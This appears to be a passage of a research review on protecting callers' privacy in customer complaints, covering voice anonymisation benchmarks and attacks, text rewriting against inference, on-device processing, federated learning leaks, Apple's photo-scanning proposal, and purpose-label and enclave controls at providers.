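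The organisers test such systems against an assumed attacker who has an altered recording and wants to know who is speaking. He also has a copy of the anonymiser and other recordings of the people he suspects. He runs those recordings through the anonymiser so that they have the same distortions, and trains a speaker-matching program on speech altered in the same way. For the complaint call, it is reasonable to assume that the attacker has the anonymiser, because the operator or its supplier would probably have chosen it.

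The matching program gives each pair of recordings a similarity score, and the attacker declares a match above some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of these two mistakes are equal. At an EER of 50%, the attacker does no better than guessing. On the unaltered recordings in the 2024 challenge, the EER was 4.6%.

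### The 2024 challenge

Thirteen teams entered 36 systems in the third VoicePrivacy Challenge, held in 2024. To measure usefulness, the organisers counted the word errors a speech recogniser made in transcribing the altered speech. They also measured how often an emotion recogniser correctly labelled altered clips as neutral, sad, angry or happy. They averaged this score over the four emotions, so guessing would score 25%. They ranked the systems by usefulness within privacy bands set at EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Twenty-eight systems reached 10%, 21 reached 20%, 15 reached 30% and six reached 40%.

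| Method | EER | Word errors | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Blends several other voices and carries over emotion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Recodes speech so as to separate speaker, content and pitch, and preserves emotion | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| For each sentence, picks at random between reading out a transcript and converting the voice | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
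| Always reads out a transcript in a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

The recoding system has the best balance, but its makers did not alter the attacker's training data as the rules required. This may have weakened the attack and made the system look better than it is.

The last row is close to a direct test of transcription. A program transcribed the speech and a synthetic voice read the transcript aloud, so none of the original sound remained. The attacker and the emotion recogniser both did barely better than guessing, while word accuracy fell only slightly. This is the best result in the table for a complaint handler who only needs to know what the customer said, and the transcript alone would serve just as well.

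The average for the random mixture can mislead because the mixture used the voice-conversion method for about 40% of sentences, and methods of that kind typically had an EER of 10% or less when used alone. On average, four of every ten sentences a caller spoke would be weakly protected.

### Emotion survives because the rules required it

The 2024 rules required entrants to preserve the speaker's emotional state. Tomashenko and colleagues give the example of call centres, which may want to send calls to outside companies for speech analytics. A high score in the emotion column is therefore good in the challenge, but for a caller who objects to having her anger scored, it measures what the anonymiser failed to remove. An operator using one of the best systems would send out a recording in which her voice was disguised but her anger was still recognisable.

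Tomashenko and colleagues consider this generally compatible with the GDPR as long as nobody can link the emotion back to the person and it does not reveal sensitive health information. A complaint call is unlikely to meet the first condition, because the customer usually gives her name or account number and the operator files the call under her account. Speaker anonymisation does not hide who made such a call, but it can still prevent the operator from using the recording to recognise her voice elsewhere, which is the kind of capability at issue in the voiceprint lawsuits.

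The published figures may also understate how much emotion can still be detected in altered speech. The organisers let the identity attacker train on altered speech but used an emotion recogniser trained only on ordinary speech, because they wanted to know how useful altered speech would be to existing tools. A company that wanted emotion scores could retrain its recogniser on altered speech.

Without retraining, the recogniser detected almost no sadness in speech from five of the systems, including the one that always read out a transcript. With three others, it got at least 80% of the happy clips right but no more than 45% of the sad ones. A company that ran an ordinary recogniser on such speech would misjudge unhappy customers, and those customers would not know why.

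The test recordings are also easier to process than phone calls. The speech for the identity and word tests came from audiobooks, read clearly by one person at a time, and the emotional speech came from ten actors. Tomashenko and colleagues note that few researchers have tested anonymisers on noisy or compressed speech such as phone calls, and that one study of noisy, spontaneous recordings found that anonymisation could distort the words.

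### Stronger attackers

*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) describes a reversed contest, in which teams tried to break existing anonymisers. It defines a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves, so a stronger attacker can lower a good score. Four of the seven systems chosen had error rates of at least 40% in 2024, but these fell to roughly 20% against the best new attackers. The paper puts the new rates above 20% in one passage and below it in another, but either way all four systems dropped out of the highest privacy band.

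The organisers built a stronger attacker into the rules of the next contest. According to *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, the attacker's matching program trains first on about 9,000 hours of speech that other software has converted from one voice to another, then on the output of the system under test. The test also includes pairs of one woman and one man, because an attacker cannot know whether the anonymiser changed the speaker's sex.

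The best of the organisers' own systems in 2024 had an EER of 34%. Under the 2026 plan, the same system scored 21%. *Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure fell to 17% after the organisers corrected a fault in their software and revised the list of test pairs. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own anonymiser, which alters speech while the person is talking, scored 32% in the 2024 test and 18% in the 2026 test. Kim and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, and some of the drop may come from the new mixed-sex pairs, which are easier to tell apart if the anonymiser leaves the speaker's sex audible. Still, an operator that bought a system because of its 2024 score would have got much less protection than it expected.

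Schneider and colleagues entered a system trained only to produce sound that a speech model would represent in the same way as the original, with a narrow bottleneck that forced it to drop detail. They did not train it to hide the speaker or to preserve emotion. It did very well on words, with 2.6% errors, and the emotion recogniser still scored 43%. Its EER of 11.4% put it in the lowest band, but the organisers' correction reduced that to 8.9%, below every band.

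They also tried censoring the speaker's identity, the method that worked badly on tweets. In the mildest version, the speech recogniser got 63% of the words wrong, and the EER before the correction rose only from 11.4% to 13.7%. The stronger versions made the speech unintelligible. Even the successful version sounded robotic, with an automated quality rating of 1.6 out of 5, against 4.1 for the original recordings. This matters little for speech recognition, but a supervisor who listens to calls all day might prefer to read transcripts.

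Two systems in the 2026 plan show how much of a person's identity lies in prosody. Both recognise the words, replace the voice and synthesise new speech. One copies the original pitch, loudness and timing, while the other estimates them from the transcript alone. Averaged over French, Spanish, English and German, the EER was 11.8% with the original prosody and 40.5% without it. Without it, the EER was about 46% in every language except English, where it was 23%. Miao and colleagues do not explain the exception. One possible reason is that two clips by the same reader often come from the same audiobook, so the words alone can reveal the match. A speech recogniser also got 22% of the words in the new speech wrong, compared with 5.7% for the originals.

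### What an average error rate conceals

The equal error rate (EER) is a poor measure of the risk to any one caller, even when the attacker is strong. It is calculated for an attacker who accepts many wrong matches. A careful attacker would set a very strict threshold, miss most people and be nearly certain about the few it identified.

Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) measured what such an attacker can achieve in *VoxGuard*. They altered recordings with one of the organisers' 2024 systems and trained a speaker-matching program on altered speech. An attacker with 30 altered clips of a suspect can average them into one profile, or compare the unknown recording with each clip and keep the highest score. Both methods had an EER of about 35%. But when the threshold let through only one in 10,000 pairs of different speakers, averaging found 0.2% of the true matches, while keeping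 the highest score found 19%, or 53% with 200 clips.

The percentages are rough because half of the 100,000 test pairs came from different speakers, so one in 10,000 means five pairs. But the hundredfold gap between the two methods is too large to dismiss on those grounds. A company that records its calls could plausibly have 200 clips of one person, since a regular customer may speak that many sentences over a few complaints.

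An operator would also rarely ask whether two particular recordings match. Šterns, Drossos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure* that the EER suits that question, whereas a real attacker may search a whole database of known people. Searching can be harder, because at one false match in 10,000 comparisons, a search through a million customers would return about 100 wrong names. But if the caller has mentioned her town and her job, the attacker may have only 50 people left to compare, and a match is then very likely to be right, so her words and voice together can identify her even when neither would alone.

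### Traits in the altered voice

Speech altered to hide a speaker's identity can still reveal their sex and accent. Tsaprazlis and colleagues also tried to recover these two traits from the altered recordings. Comparing clips for similarity worked no better than chance. They then took existing models that had learned to recognise the traits in ordinary speech, and trained simple classifiers on the numbers those models produced for altered speech. The researchers describe the classifiers' accuracy on both traits as near-perfect, but give no figures.

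*Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) reports a very different result for the same anonymiser. Its classifiers identified a speaker's sex 99% of the time from ordinary speech but only 53% of the time from altered speech, about the same as guessing. The results probably differ mainly because Rahman and colleagues trained their classifiers only on ordinary speech, while the VoxGuard team trained theirs on altered speech. An operator that supplies the anonymiser could also train classifiers on altered speech.

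The VoxGuard result may still overstate the problem. The researchers chose the replacement voices by sex and accent, so the classifiers may have been recognising traits of the new voice rather than traces of the original. If so, an anonymiser could avoid much of the leak by choosing replacement voices at random, though the speech would keep the original speaker's rhythm and pronunciation.

Rahman and colleagues then tested whether a few rough traits could identify a speaker. They used YouTube recordings of 72 celebrities and sorted them by sex, age group, accent and profession. Of the 72, 39% had a combination of traits that no one else shared. In the attack, classifiers guessed the four traits from one short clip. The attacker then looked for a known person whose own recordings had produced the same four guesses, picking at random if several matched. The attack identified the right person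 33% of the time from ordinary speech and between 18% and 29% of the time from altered speech, depending on the anonymiser. Picking names at random would succeed 1.4% of the time.

An attacker can use inaccurate guesses to identify someone if the guesses are consistent. If a classifier always labels a Scottish speaker as Irish, that label identifies him as well as the correct one would.

In a second version the attacker compared the guesses with people's true profiles, which he might find on Wikipedia. Rahman and colleagues report that two anonymisers made this attack more successful, with rates of 38% and 42% compared with 28% for ordinary speech. These figures are hard to accept. A match requires all four guesses to be right, but for the anonymiser with the 38% rate, the classifier guessed the speaker's profession correctly only 26% of the time. The calculation may leave out clips that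 matched nobody.

The attack would also quickly become less effective as the number of customers grew. The four traits allow 1,044 combinations, so with a million customers, almost a thousand people would share each profile on average. The operator could use such traits to narrow the list of possible callers, but not to identify one. Callers may still object to revealing the traits themselves, because a sales team could treat people with a certain accent differently without knowing their names.

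There is less evidence on illness. Tomashenko and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues of people with speech disorders such as dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech slurred. The altered recordings hid the speakers' identities and remained useful for diagnosis. That is useful to a hospital that wants to share recordings with researchers, but it also means that a new voice might not conceal a customer's early Parkinson's disease, which can cause dysarthria. The study covered disorders that affect speech directly, so it provides little evidence about depression. The recogniser's failure to detect sadness in some altered speech does not show that altering a voice hides depression, because actors performed the sadness and nobody retrained the recogniser.

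An operator can choose an anonymiser that strips out prosody and replaces the accent, so the caller reveals much less. But the more it strips out, the closer the result comes to a synthetic voice reading a transcript, with only the caller's words left.

### Rewriting the words

The usual way to clean a text is to delete names, account numbers and similar details, as Crisis Text Line did before it shared conversations, but this leaves the surrounding clues to a person's identity.

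*SynthPAI* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues) illustrates the problem with an invented comment about Tokyo. The writer mentions an angry spirit, back alleys that mix the look of old video games with the calm of temples, and trouble at work in game development. A commercial tool replaced the city, the spirit's name and several other words with asterisks. A language model still inferred from the mixture of games, temples and spirits that the writer was a game developer in Tokyo.

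The comment is one of more than 7,800 that AI agents wrote while playing 300 invented people, so that researchers can study such inferences without profiling anyone real. GPT-4 matched about 78% of the labels for the writers' traits, and the commercial tool lowered its accuracy only a little. Clues planted by one model may be easier for another to detect, but the tool had also done little to protect the real Reddit users.

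A language model can do better than a list of forbidden words because it can report its own guesses. A rewriting program can use it in a loop:

1. The model reads the text, guesses the traits that the writer wants to hide, and names the clues behind each guess.
2. The model, or a second one, rewrites those passages to be more general and leaves the rest alone.
3. The first model guesses again from the new text.
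4. The loop stops when the guesses fail or when further changes would spoil the message.

Suppose a customer writes to her broadband company, "I'm hooked up to the machine three mornings a week, so your engineer can't come before noon on Mondays, Wednesdays or Fridays." She names no illness, but a model would probably guess dialysis. A name filter would find nothing to delete. The loop would flag the machine and the three mornings, and might rewrite the message as "Please send the engineer in the afternoon." In this case data minimisation would not stop the company from arranging the visit, because the original message contained more than that purpose needed.

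Other messages are harder to shorten. A customer complaining that an engineer unplugged her medical equipment has to mention the equipment. A rewriting model needs the declared purpose to determine whether such a detail is necessary, and it can only hide traits that someone has asked it to guess.

The loop is also only as good as the model that does the guessing. Once a company has stored a rewritten message, it can try again with a newer model, just as stronger attackers defeated the protection on recordings that had seemed safe in 2024. Reducing the message to a plain request for an afternoon visit guards against this better than swapping individual words, because it leaves few clues for a future model.

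People could rewrite their own messages, but they aren't very good at it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) surveyed 240 people in the United States. Participants read short texts and judged which personal traits a model could infer, doing only a little better than chance. They then saw the inference, said how much it concerned them, and were asked to rewrite the text to block the inference while preserving the original meaning.

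Participants' rewrites succeeded in 28% of cases, which was better than Rescriber, a recent tool for removing personal details, but worse than ChatGPT. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. This is to be expected if the clue lies in the facts, since a paraphrase like "three times a week I'm attached to the machine" reveals the same thing as the original. Participants did better when they made a statement more abstract or added ambiguity, for example by writing "I'm busy some mornings".

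The people surveyed knew that the subject was inference and had already seen the particular inference they were trying to block. A customer typing an angry complaint has neither advantage, so advising her to be careful about what she writes would probably work less than 28% of the time.

ChatGPT gives better results, but the customer has to send her original message to OpenAI, the company that runs it. She would be hiding her dialysis from the broadband company while disclosing it to OpenAI. A rewriting model that ran on her own phone would avoid this.

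## Processing data on the person's own device

If a customer rewrites a message on her own phone before sending it, nobody else receives the original. Her phone could also turn her speech into text and send only the text, so the operator would never hold a recording. This cannot work for an ordinary phone call, because the sound has to reach the person at the other end, but the operator could offer an app that takes spoken complaints and transcribes them on the phone.

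### From the microphone to the text

*Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a system that keeps all the work local. It consists of a small wearable device with a microphone and camera, and a phone that does the computing. A request passes through four steps:

1. *Capture.* The wearable listens for a wake word, a set phrase that tells it to start recording. It then streams the request to the phone over Wi-Fi.
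2. *Recognition.* The phone cleans up the sound and transcribes it with Apple's on-device speech recogniser, which the developers set to work without network access.
3. *Answer.* Software on the phone handles simple commands directly and passes open questions to a language model that also runs on the phone.
4. *Reply.* The phone turns the answer into speech and streams it back.

A complaint app would stop after the second step and send the transcript to the operator. The phone would need the audio only during transcription, although the app's developer could choose to save it.

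Local processing protects speakers best when they also control the software. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes an app that one of its authors, who has a speech disability, wrote for his own use. The app sends his speech over an encrypted connection to a computer he owns, which recognises the words. He uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to collaborators who cannot understand his speech. No company can put those recordings to a new use. With the complaint app, by contrast, the operator writes the software, even though the customer owns the phone.

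### What the operator loses and what it keeps

If the customer's device transcribes her speech and sends only the text, the operator cannot use that text to match her voice or score her tone. Because the operator never held the recording, it also cannot run the audio of an old complaint through a better model five years later, train a depression detector on it, or give it to the police. Changing its terms of service would not remove these limits, and few other controls restrict an operator this firmly.

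When a phone transcribes a customer's speech and sends the operator only the transcript, the operator can still learn whatever her words reveal. The app could also score her anger before discarding the audio and attach the score to the transcript. The operator would then have an inference outside the declared purpose without ever holding the recording.

An ordinary computer is powerful enough to process personal data locally. The program in *EmotionAI* (Mak, Ihianle and Machado, 2026) transcribes a recorded interview, estimates the emotion in each passage and answers questions about the speakers. It processed a two-minute interview in 157 seconds on a desktop PC without using the graphics chip or contacting any outside service. It also gives each speaker a composure score from 0 to 100, which an app could send in a single byte.

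The program's emotion classifier was right on only 48.8% of acted clips covering four emotions, compared with 24.9% for random guessing. It recognised 87.5% of the angry clips but only 0.5% of the sad ones. When the researchers shuffled the emotion scores among the passages of the interview, the program still answered every question and cited the wrong scores as evidence. An app with the same flaws would send the operator unreliable judgements without a recording to check them against.

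*EmotionAI* also raises the question of whose device counts as local. The recording stays on the interviewer's computer, but it includes the interviewee's voice, so the interviewee's data is on someone else's device, as it would be with a provider.

### Why "local" does not settle the purpose

Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, make a general argument about assistants built into operating systems. Running a model on the device determines where the computation happens. It does not determine which data the assistant combines, what it remembers or what it sends out when it acts for the user. A local meeting assistant could still draw on the calendar, private email and its own earlier guesses about a colleague. Chung and Badhe list six ways in which this can go wrong:

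- *Access expansion.* The assistant reaches data that its task does not need.
- *Context collapse.* Information from one part of someone's life affects another, as when private messages influence a work document.
- *Inference amplification.* The assistant produces a sensitive fact that no single source stated.
- *Persistence and secondary use.* Data or conclusions remain available after the task is finished.
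- *Actionable disclosure.* The assistant reveals something by acting, for example by putting it in an email.
- *Governance drift.* An update changes what the assistant may read, keep or send after somebody has reviewed it.

Several of these problems can arise when software sends its maker reports about errors and usage, or when a device passes a request it cannot handle to a cloud service, which is called *fallback*. Some cloud services run such requests in sealed hardware, which limits what their operators can see.

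Chung and Badhe propose auditing one *feature boundary* at a time, meaning one capability together with its data sources, memory, tools, network routes, logs and dependence on updates. The auditor must list anything outside the boundary separately, so that a good result for an assistant's speech recogniser is not mistaken for a good result for the whole assistant. The auditor rates five aspects from 0 to 3. Level 1 covers broad controls, level 2 requires controls designed for the particular feature, and level 3 requires tests showing that those controls work. Missing evidence is recorded as "undetermined", and a 0 requires evidence that a control is absent.

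They applied the method to the companies' public documents. The table shows the three on-device systems, where a dash means undetermined.

| System | Access to data | Limits on inference | Memory | Tools and fallback | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models (text model for apps) | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Android AICore with Gemini Nano (model for apps) | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
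| Microsoft Recall (searchable screen history) | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |

The "Limits on inference" column is the most relevant to secondary inference. Level 1 in that column means that the documents describe who or what can access the data, or contain a general safety statement. Level 2 requires limits such as checks on sensitive outputs, and the auditors found none documented for any of the three. The companies may have unpublished controls.

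Products at the same level can also be very different. Android and Recall are both at level 2 for memory, but Android's rating is based on a specification that the service does not retain requests, while Recall's is based on an account of what it does retain. Recall retains a lot because its purpose is to save images of the screen and make them searchable. Microsoft says the device stores and analyses these images without using the cloud, but that does not protect a person whose abusive partner can open the same account.

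Chung and Badhe also specify tests. An auditor would hide a marker word and a note about medical leave in someone's personal email, then ask the assistant to prepare for a meeting using only work files. The assistant would fail if it used or paraphrased the note. The auditor would repeat the test after each update. Chung and Badhe have not run these tests, and they would not accept twelve runs without a failure as a pass unless there was also a record of what the assistant could access.

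Their method assumes a provider that may be careless or change its policy but does not deliberately steal data. That is a large assumption, since the maker of an operating system could read everything on the device. Both researchers work for Google, which makes one of the systems they assessed. The operator in the complaint example has less power than an operating system maker, because phones generally prevent one app from reading another's data. It controls only its own app and whatever the customer allows that app to reach.

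### Training a shared model without collecting speech

Amazon explains in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* that it needs recordings of real requests from a wide range of customers so that Alexa can handle different accents, vocabularies and noisy rooms. Federated learning lets providers train on such speech while the recordings stay on people's devices, because the server combines only the changes that each device makes to a shared model.

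Tests by Al-Ali and colleagues showed that those changes can still reveal personal attributes, and that age group and accent were the easiest to infer. Their attack assumed a server that followed the procedure correctly but examined what each device returned. It required no recording of the target.

The attacker collects public recordings of speakers whose attributes are known and trains a separate copy of the shared model on each one. He reduces every copy to a short profile of the average, spread, minimum and maximum of each block of numbers in the model. For OpenAI's Whisper, this turns 244 million numbers into 1,916. He then averages the profiles for each group, such as native and non-native speakers, and assigns the target to the group whose average is closest to her profile.

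It is worrying that such a crude method works. Sending back only part of the model might not help much, since any single layer of the Wav2Vec2 model revealed age about as well as the whole. Emotion was harder to detect. The changes to Whisper separated happy from sad speech 75% of the time and calm from fearful speech 73% of the time, but the changes to the other two models did little better than guessing on both.

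The researchers think the leaks occur because unfamiliar speech forces larger corrections. If so, federated learning would protect people least when they speak in ways that were rare in the original training data.

The experiment made the attack easier because everybody read the same sentence in the tests of sex, age and accent, and the server saw each device's changes separately. With *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined changes from many devices, this particular attack would have no individual model to examine. But the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists an attack, tested on images, that infers private properties of participants from the shared model even with secure aggregation. Another defence is to add noise under differential privacy, which *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*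 (2023) explores for speech. Al-Ali and colleagues tested neither defence.

### How Amazon withdrew local processing

In 2021 Amazon introduced on-device processing of spoken requests for some Echo smart speakers, according to SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*. Customers could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", but calls, messages and the samples used to teach Alexa a person's voice still went to the cloud, according to an Amazon help page quoted in *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature*.

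Amazon ended the option on 28 March 2025. It emailed the customers who used it to say that it was adding generative AI features that rely on cloud processing, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. Amazon said under 0.03% of customers used the option. It worked on only three Echo models, and only in the United States with the language set to English, so the low figure is weak evidence of how many people would have wanted it.

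The technical reason is plausible for a smart speaker. Iqbal, a researcher quoted in WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, notes that such devices lack the power to run large AI models, though he criticises the lack of transparency. But speech recognition does not need a large model. An Echo that could already transcribe requests could have kept doing so and sent only the text to the new assistant, whereas Amazon chose a design that also gives it the audio.

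Amazon moved the affected customers to a setting called "Don't save recordings". Under the current terms, Amazon deletes their recordings after processing them but keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a conversation, partly to improve its services. If it trains a system on a customer's data, it may keep that system after deleting the data. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* add that requests can influence advertising, so someone who asks for recipe ideas may see advertisements for cooking utensils.

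Echo devices still detect the wake word themselves and send no audio until they register it. Amazon's servers then check the recording again and stop processing if the detection was wrong, but some audio has already left the home by then. Phones can do more locally. Apple's recogniser can transcribe speech offline, as the wearable system shows, and Android and Apple both provide an on-device language model that apps can use. However, an app may still send a request to a server even when the phone could handle it locally.

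Amazon's change forced customers to accept a new arrangement or stop speaking to a device they had bought for that purpose, though it did not give the company any audio they had already kept at home. The protection offered by the microphone button on Echo devices is harder to remove because, according to Amazon, the button cuts power to the microphones. A company can change a software setting through an update, but it cannot easily reconnect a circuit in a customer's home.

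### Scanning on the device for new targets

A device that analyses its owner's data can also be used to send information about her to others. In August 2021 Apple proposed checking photographs on iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to its iCloud storage. Software would turn each photograph into a *perceptual hash*, a short code that stays the same when someone resizes or crops the picture, and compare it with an encrypted list of codes for known images. Apple could read the matches only after an account reached about 30 of them, and its staff would then look at low-resolution copies before reporting anyone.

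In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argue that nobody could keep a scanner on people's own devices to its declared purpose. The scanner checks codes for pictures against a list, whatever the pictures show, so adding images of a protest to the list would make it search for protesters. A software update could extend it to text or speech. Governments could demand both changes, and the law in several democracies already lets them require companies to retarget existing scanners. There was a precedent in China, which from 2009 required PC makers to install Green Dam, software advertised as a pornography filter that also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities.

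Apple (2021) had anticipated part of this objection. It would add an image to its list only if child safety organisations in two countries had each supplied it. The same list would ship inside the operating system to every user in the world, and Apple would publish a short code computed from it so that anyone could check that their phone had the same list. 9to5Mac (2021) quoted an Apple statement that the company would refuse any government's demand to add other images.

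Abelson and colleagues reply that two governments can collude, and that Apple's refusal is only a policy. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres run by a state-owned company. The list of images also has to stay secret, because publishing them would be a crime, so the public cannot see what the scanner is looking for.

Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, defend scanning of this kind. Both were technical directors at British intelligence and security agencies, though they note that the paper is not meant to represent government policy. They accept that the scanning could come to be used for other purposes, but think the fix is relatively simple. Child protection charities would agree on one list of images and publish a code that represents its contents. The scanner would not run with any other version, and independent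 auditors would inspect the images in private. They concede that the auditors would need legal permission, and that the public would still have to trust the charities to some extent.

These safeguards work well against secret additions to the list, because an official who added an image would change the published code and an auditor could ask why. They do much less to prevent additions made openly by law. If a parliament required the list to include terrorist propaganda, the charities would publish a new code, the auditors would confirm that the list matched the law, and every safeguard would work as designed. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but it withdrew its proposal before that promise was tested.

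The reply also depends on the target being a fixed list of known pictures. An auditor can inspect such a list, and software can be built to run only with that list. No comparable list exists for an app that looks for anger in a voice or signs of depression in a message. If a general-purpose model on the phone did this detection, its target would be a sentence in its instructions, which the developer could rewrite in the next update.

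Outsiders can take apart software that runs on their own devices, which they cannot do with a program on the operator's servers. In August 2021, researchers extracted an early version of Apple's image-matching program from its software. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, people had made harmless pictures that the program wrongly matched to other pictures. Researchers could examine the complaint app the same way and might find the code that scores anger before the audio is deleted.

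## Tying data and models to a permitted use inside the provider

The operator receives the full content of an ordinary phone call and of most written complaints. Engineers can tie this data to the declared purpose in two main ways. They can attach a *purpose label*, a machine-readable tag that lists the permitted uses, and have software check it whenever a program accesses the data. Or they can process the data in an *enclave*, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that hides its contents from whoever runs the machine.

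### Asking for a reason at each read

Ordinary access control determines who may open a file, regardless of why. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) argued that database systems should take responsibility for the privacy of the data they manage. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) developed a check that a database can run on every query.

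An organisation can arrange its purposes in a tree. "Marketing" might branch into "direct" and "third-party", and "third-party" into email and post. Each piece of data has a list of allowed purposes and may have a list of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose allows everything below it in the tree, while prohibiting one rules out everything below and above it. The database grants a query access to the data only if the query's purpose is allowed and not prohibited.

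The computer can do this almost instantly, but it needs the query's real purpose. Byun and colleagues consider asking employees to state it each time, and admit that this relies entirely on their honesty. Flock's search form had the same weakness. The database could instead register each program for one purpose, but they note that this fails for complex applications that use data for several purposes. Or it could infer the purpose from the circumstances, for example when a shipping clerk looks up an address during office hours. They chose to have employees state the purpose and planned to check it against the employee's role.

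Their design also does not cover what a program does with the data after reading them. An employee with a good reason to open the complaints table could copy it into a new table with no label.

### Carrying the label along

Meta's system, Policy Zones, deals with copies too, and appears to be the largest documented deployment of purpose labels. Meta (2024) explains that it used to rely on checks written into individual programs and on access lists for individual datasets. These required a separate dataset for each purpose and constant audits, and they broke down once a single privacy requirement affected dozens of systems. Policy Zones instead uses *information flow control*, which restricts where data may go after a program has read them. A July post by Meta (2025) follows records about messages, such as delivery times, through the system:

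1. *Tag.* The software that collects the records labels them MESSAGING_DATA.
2. *Carry.* Any dataset computed from them must have the same label, so its restrictions are at least as strict.
3. *Check.* When someone runs a database query, software works out which datasets it reads and writes, and compares its purpose with the purposes that the label permits. If the query passes, the software issues a signed token, which the storage system examines before it releases the data.
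4. *Log, then block.* A new label first runs in a mode that only records violations. After engineers have fixed these, the system starts to block any new ones.

Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. Introducing one complex requirement can require the work of hundreds or thousands of engineers.

Strict inheritance also spreads labels too far. Suppose an analyst counts the month's billing complaints for the annual report. The count inherits the label of the transcripts it comes from, so the system keeps it out of the report even though it reveals nothing about any caller. Engineers call this *label creep*. Meta's remedy is *reclassification*, an approved exception that stops the label from passing to a particular output, for instance after expert review. A careless exception could let restricted data through,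 because a table called "contact priority" may look harmless but contain anger scores.

Policy Zones works best on database queries, whose inputs and outputs are explicit. Programs in general-purpose languages are harder to follow, and for some of them Meta has gone back to keeping the data in separate stores. Meta also abandoned an early policy language that could express intricate rules, because engineers could not understand why the system had blocked them. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by one of the system's engineers, lists translating high-level privacy restrictions into code as one of the challenges of designing the system.

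The labels also follow data into models. A spam filter trained on messaging records inherits the MESSAGING_DATA label. According to an October post by Meta (2025), a training job on protected data starts only if its purpose is permitted for every dataset it uses. Such a system would have helped with the request that Crisis Text Line sent to Loris. If both had used one, they could have listed every model Loris trained on the conversations and deleted those models too.

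Policy Zones restricts Meta's engineers much more than it restricts Meta itself. The company limits which employees can create or remove a label, but it also decides what each label permits, and outsiders cannot inspect the settings.

### The complaint call under a label

The mobile operator could write a short policy for its calls:

- *Label:* COMPLAINT_CALL
- *Covers:* the recording, the transcript and anything computed from them
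- *Permitted purposes:* handling the complaint, and checking that staff quoted the refund rules correctly
- *Prohibited purposes:* marketing, sales and the rating of customers
- *Deletion:* the recording after six months, the transcript after two years

Staff use a support tool built on a general-purpose model, which the operator has registered for handling complaints. The table shows what the label system would do with four requests.

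| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The support tool reads the transcript to write a summary | Allows it | The tool's purpose is on the list |
| A sales program reads the transcript | Blocks it | Sales is a prohibited purpose |
| An analyst copies anger scores from the support tool into the marketing database | Blocks it | The scores inherit the label |
| The support tool reads the transcript to look for signs of depression | Allows it | The tool's purpose is on the list |

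The system cannot separate the summary from the depression estimate because the same program reads the same file for the same registered purpose. The only difference is a sentence in the instructions, which the check does not interpret. Meta's October post describes recording which model handled a request, what went into it and what came out, so an auditor could find the sentence later, but the enforcement it describes happens at the start of training.

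*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides what an AI system may do into four sets of rights: which data it may access, what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. Access control covers only the data. Purpose labels add rules about where results can go, which benefits the caller. Budapest Bank used one nightly score for customer service, customer retention and staff assessment, and labels would have forced it to seek permission for each use. But neither method controls the inference itself. Labels stop software from sending the depression estimate to the marketing database, but the employee who asked for the estimate can still read it on the screen and adjust her offer.

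An operator could narrow the gap by registering each instruction as if it were a separate program. Staff would choose "summarise" or "draft a reply" from a menu, and nobody could add an instruction without a review. This would remove much of the flexibility that leads companies to buy general-purpose models. The customer would also have to rely on the operator to enforce its own menu.

### Sealing the program

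Enclaves are meant to reduce that reliance. The hardware can produce a *remote attestation*, a signed statement of which program the enclave is running. A customer's phone can check the statement against a list of approved programs before it sends anything.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a service of this kind, which runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. A request goes through these steps:

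1. The phone prepares the request and asks for a group of available servers. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, so nobody can easily steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation. It accepts a server only if its software matches an entry in a public log from which Apple cannot remove anything unnoticed.
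3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the accepted servers can read it.
4. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging. Only a fixed set of performance measurements can leave them. Temporary storage becomes unreadable whenever a server restarts, because the hardware discards the old encryption key.

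Apple promised to publish every version of the software in use, some of the source code, and tools that let researchers run a server's software on a Mac. It also pays for reports of serious flaws. But it allowed itself up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it, so phones could be using software that researchers have not yet seen. Apple also decides which software is legitimate. The log would expose a version that kept people's requests, but it would not prevent Apple from releasing one.

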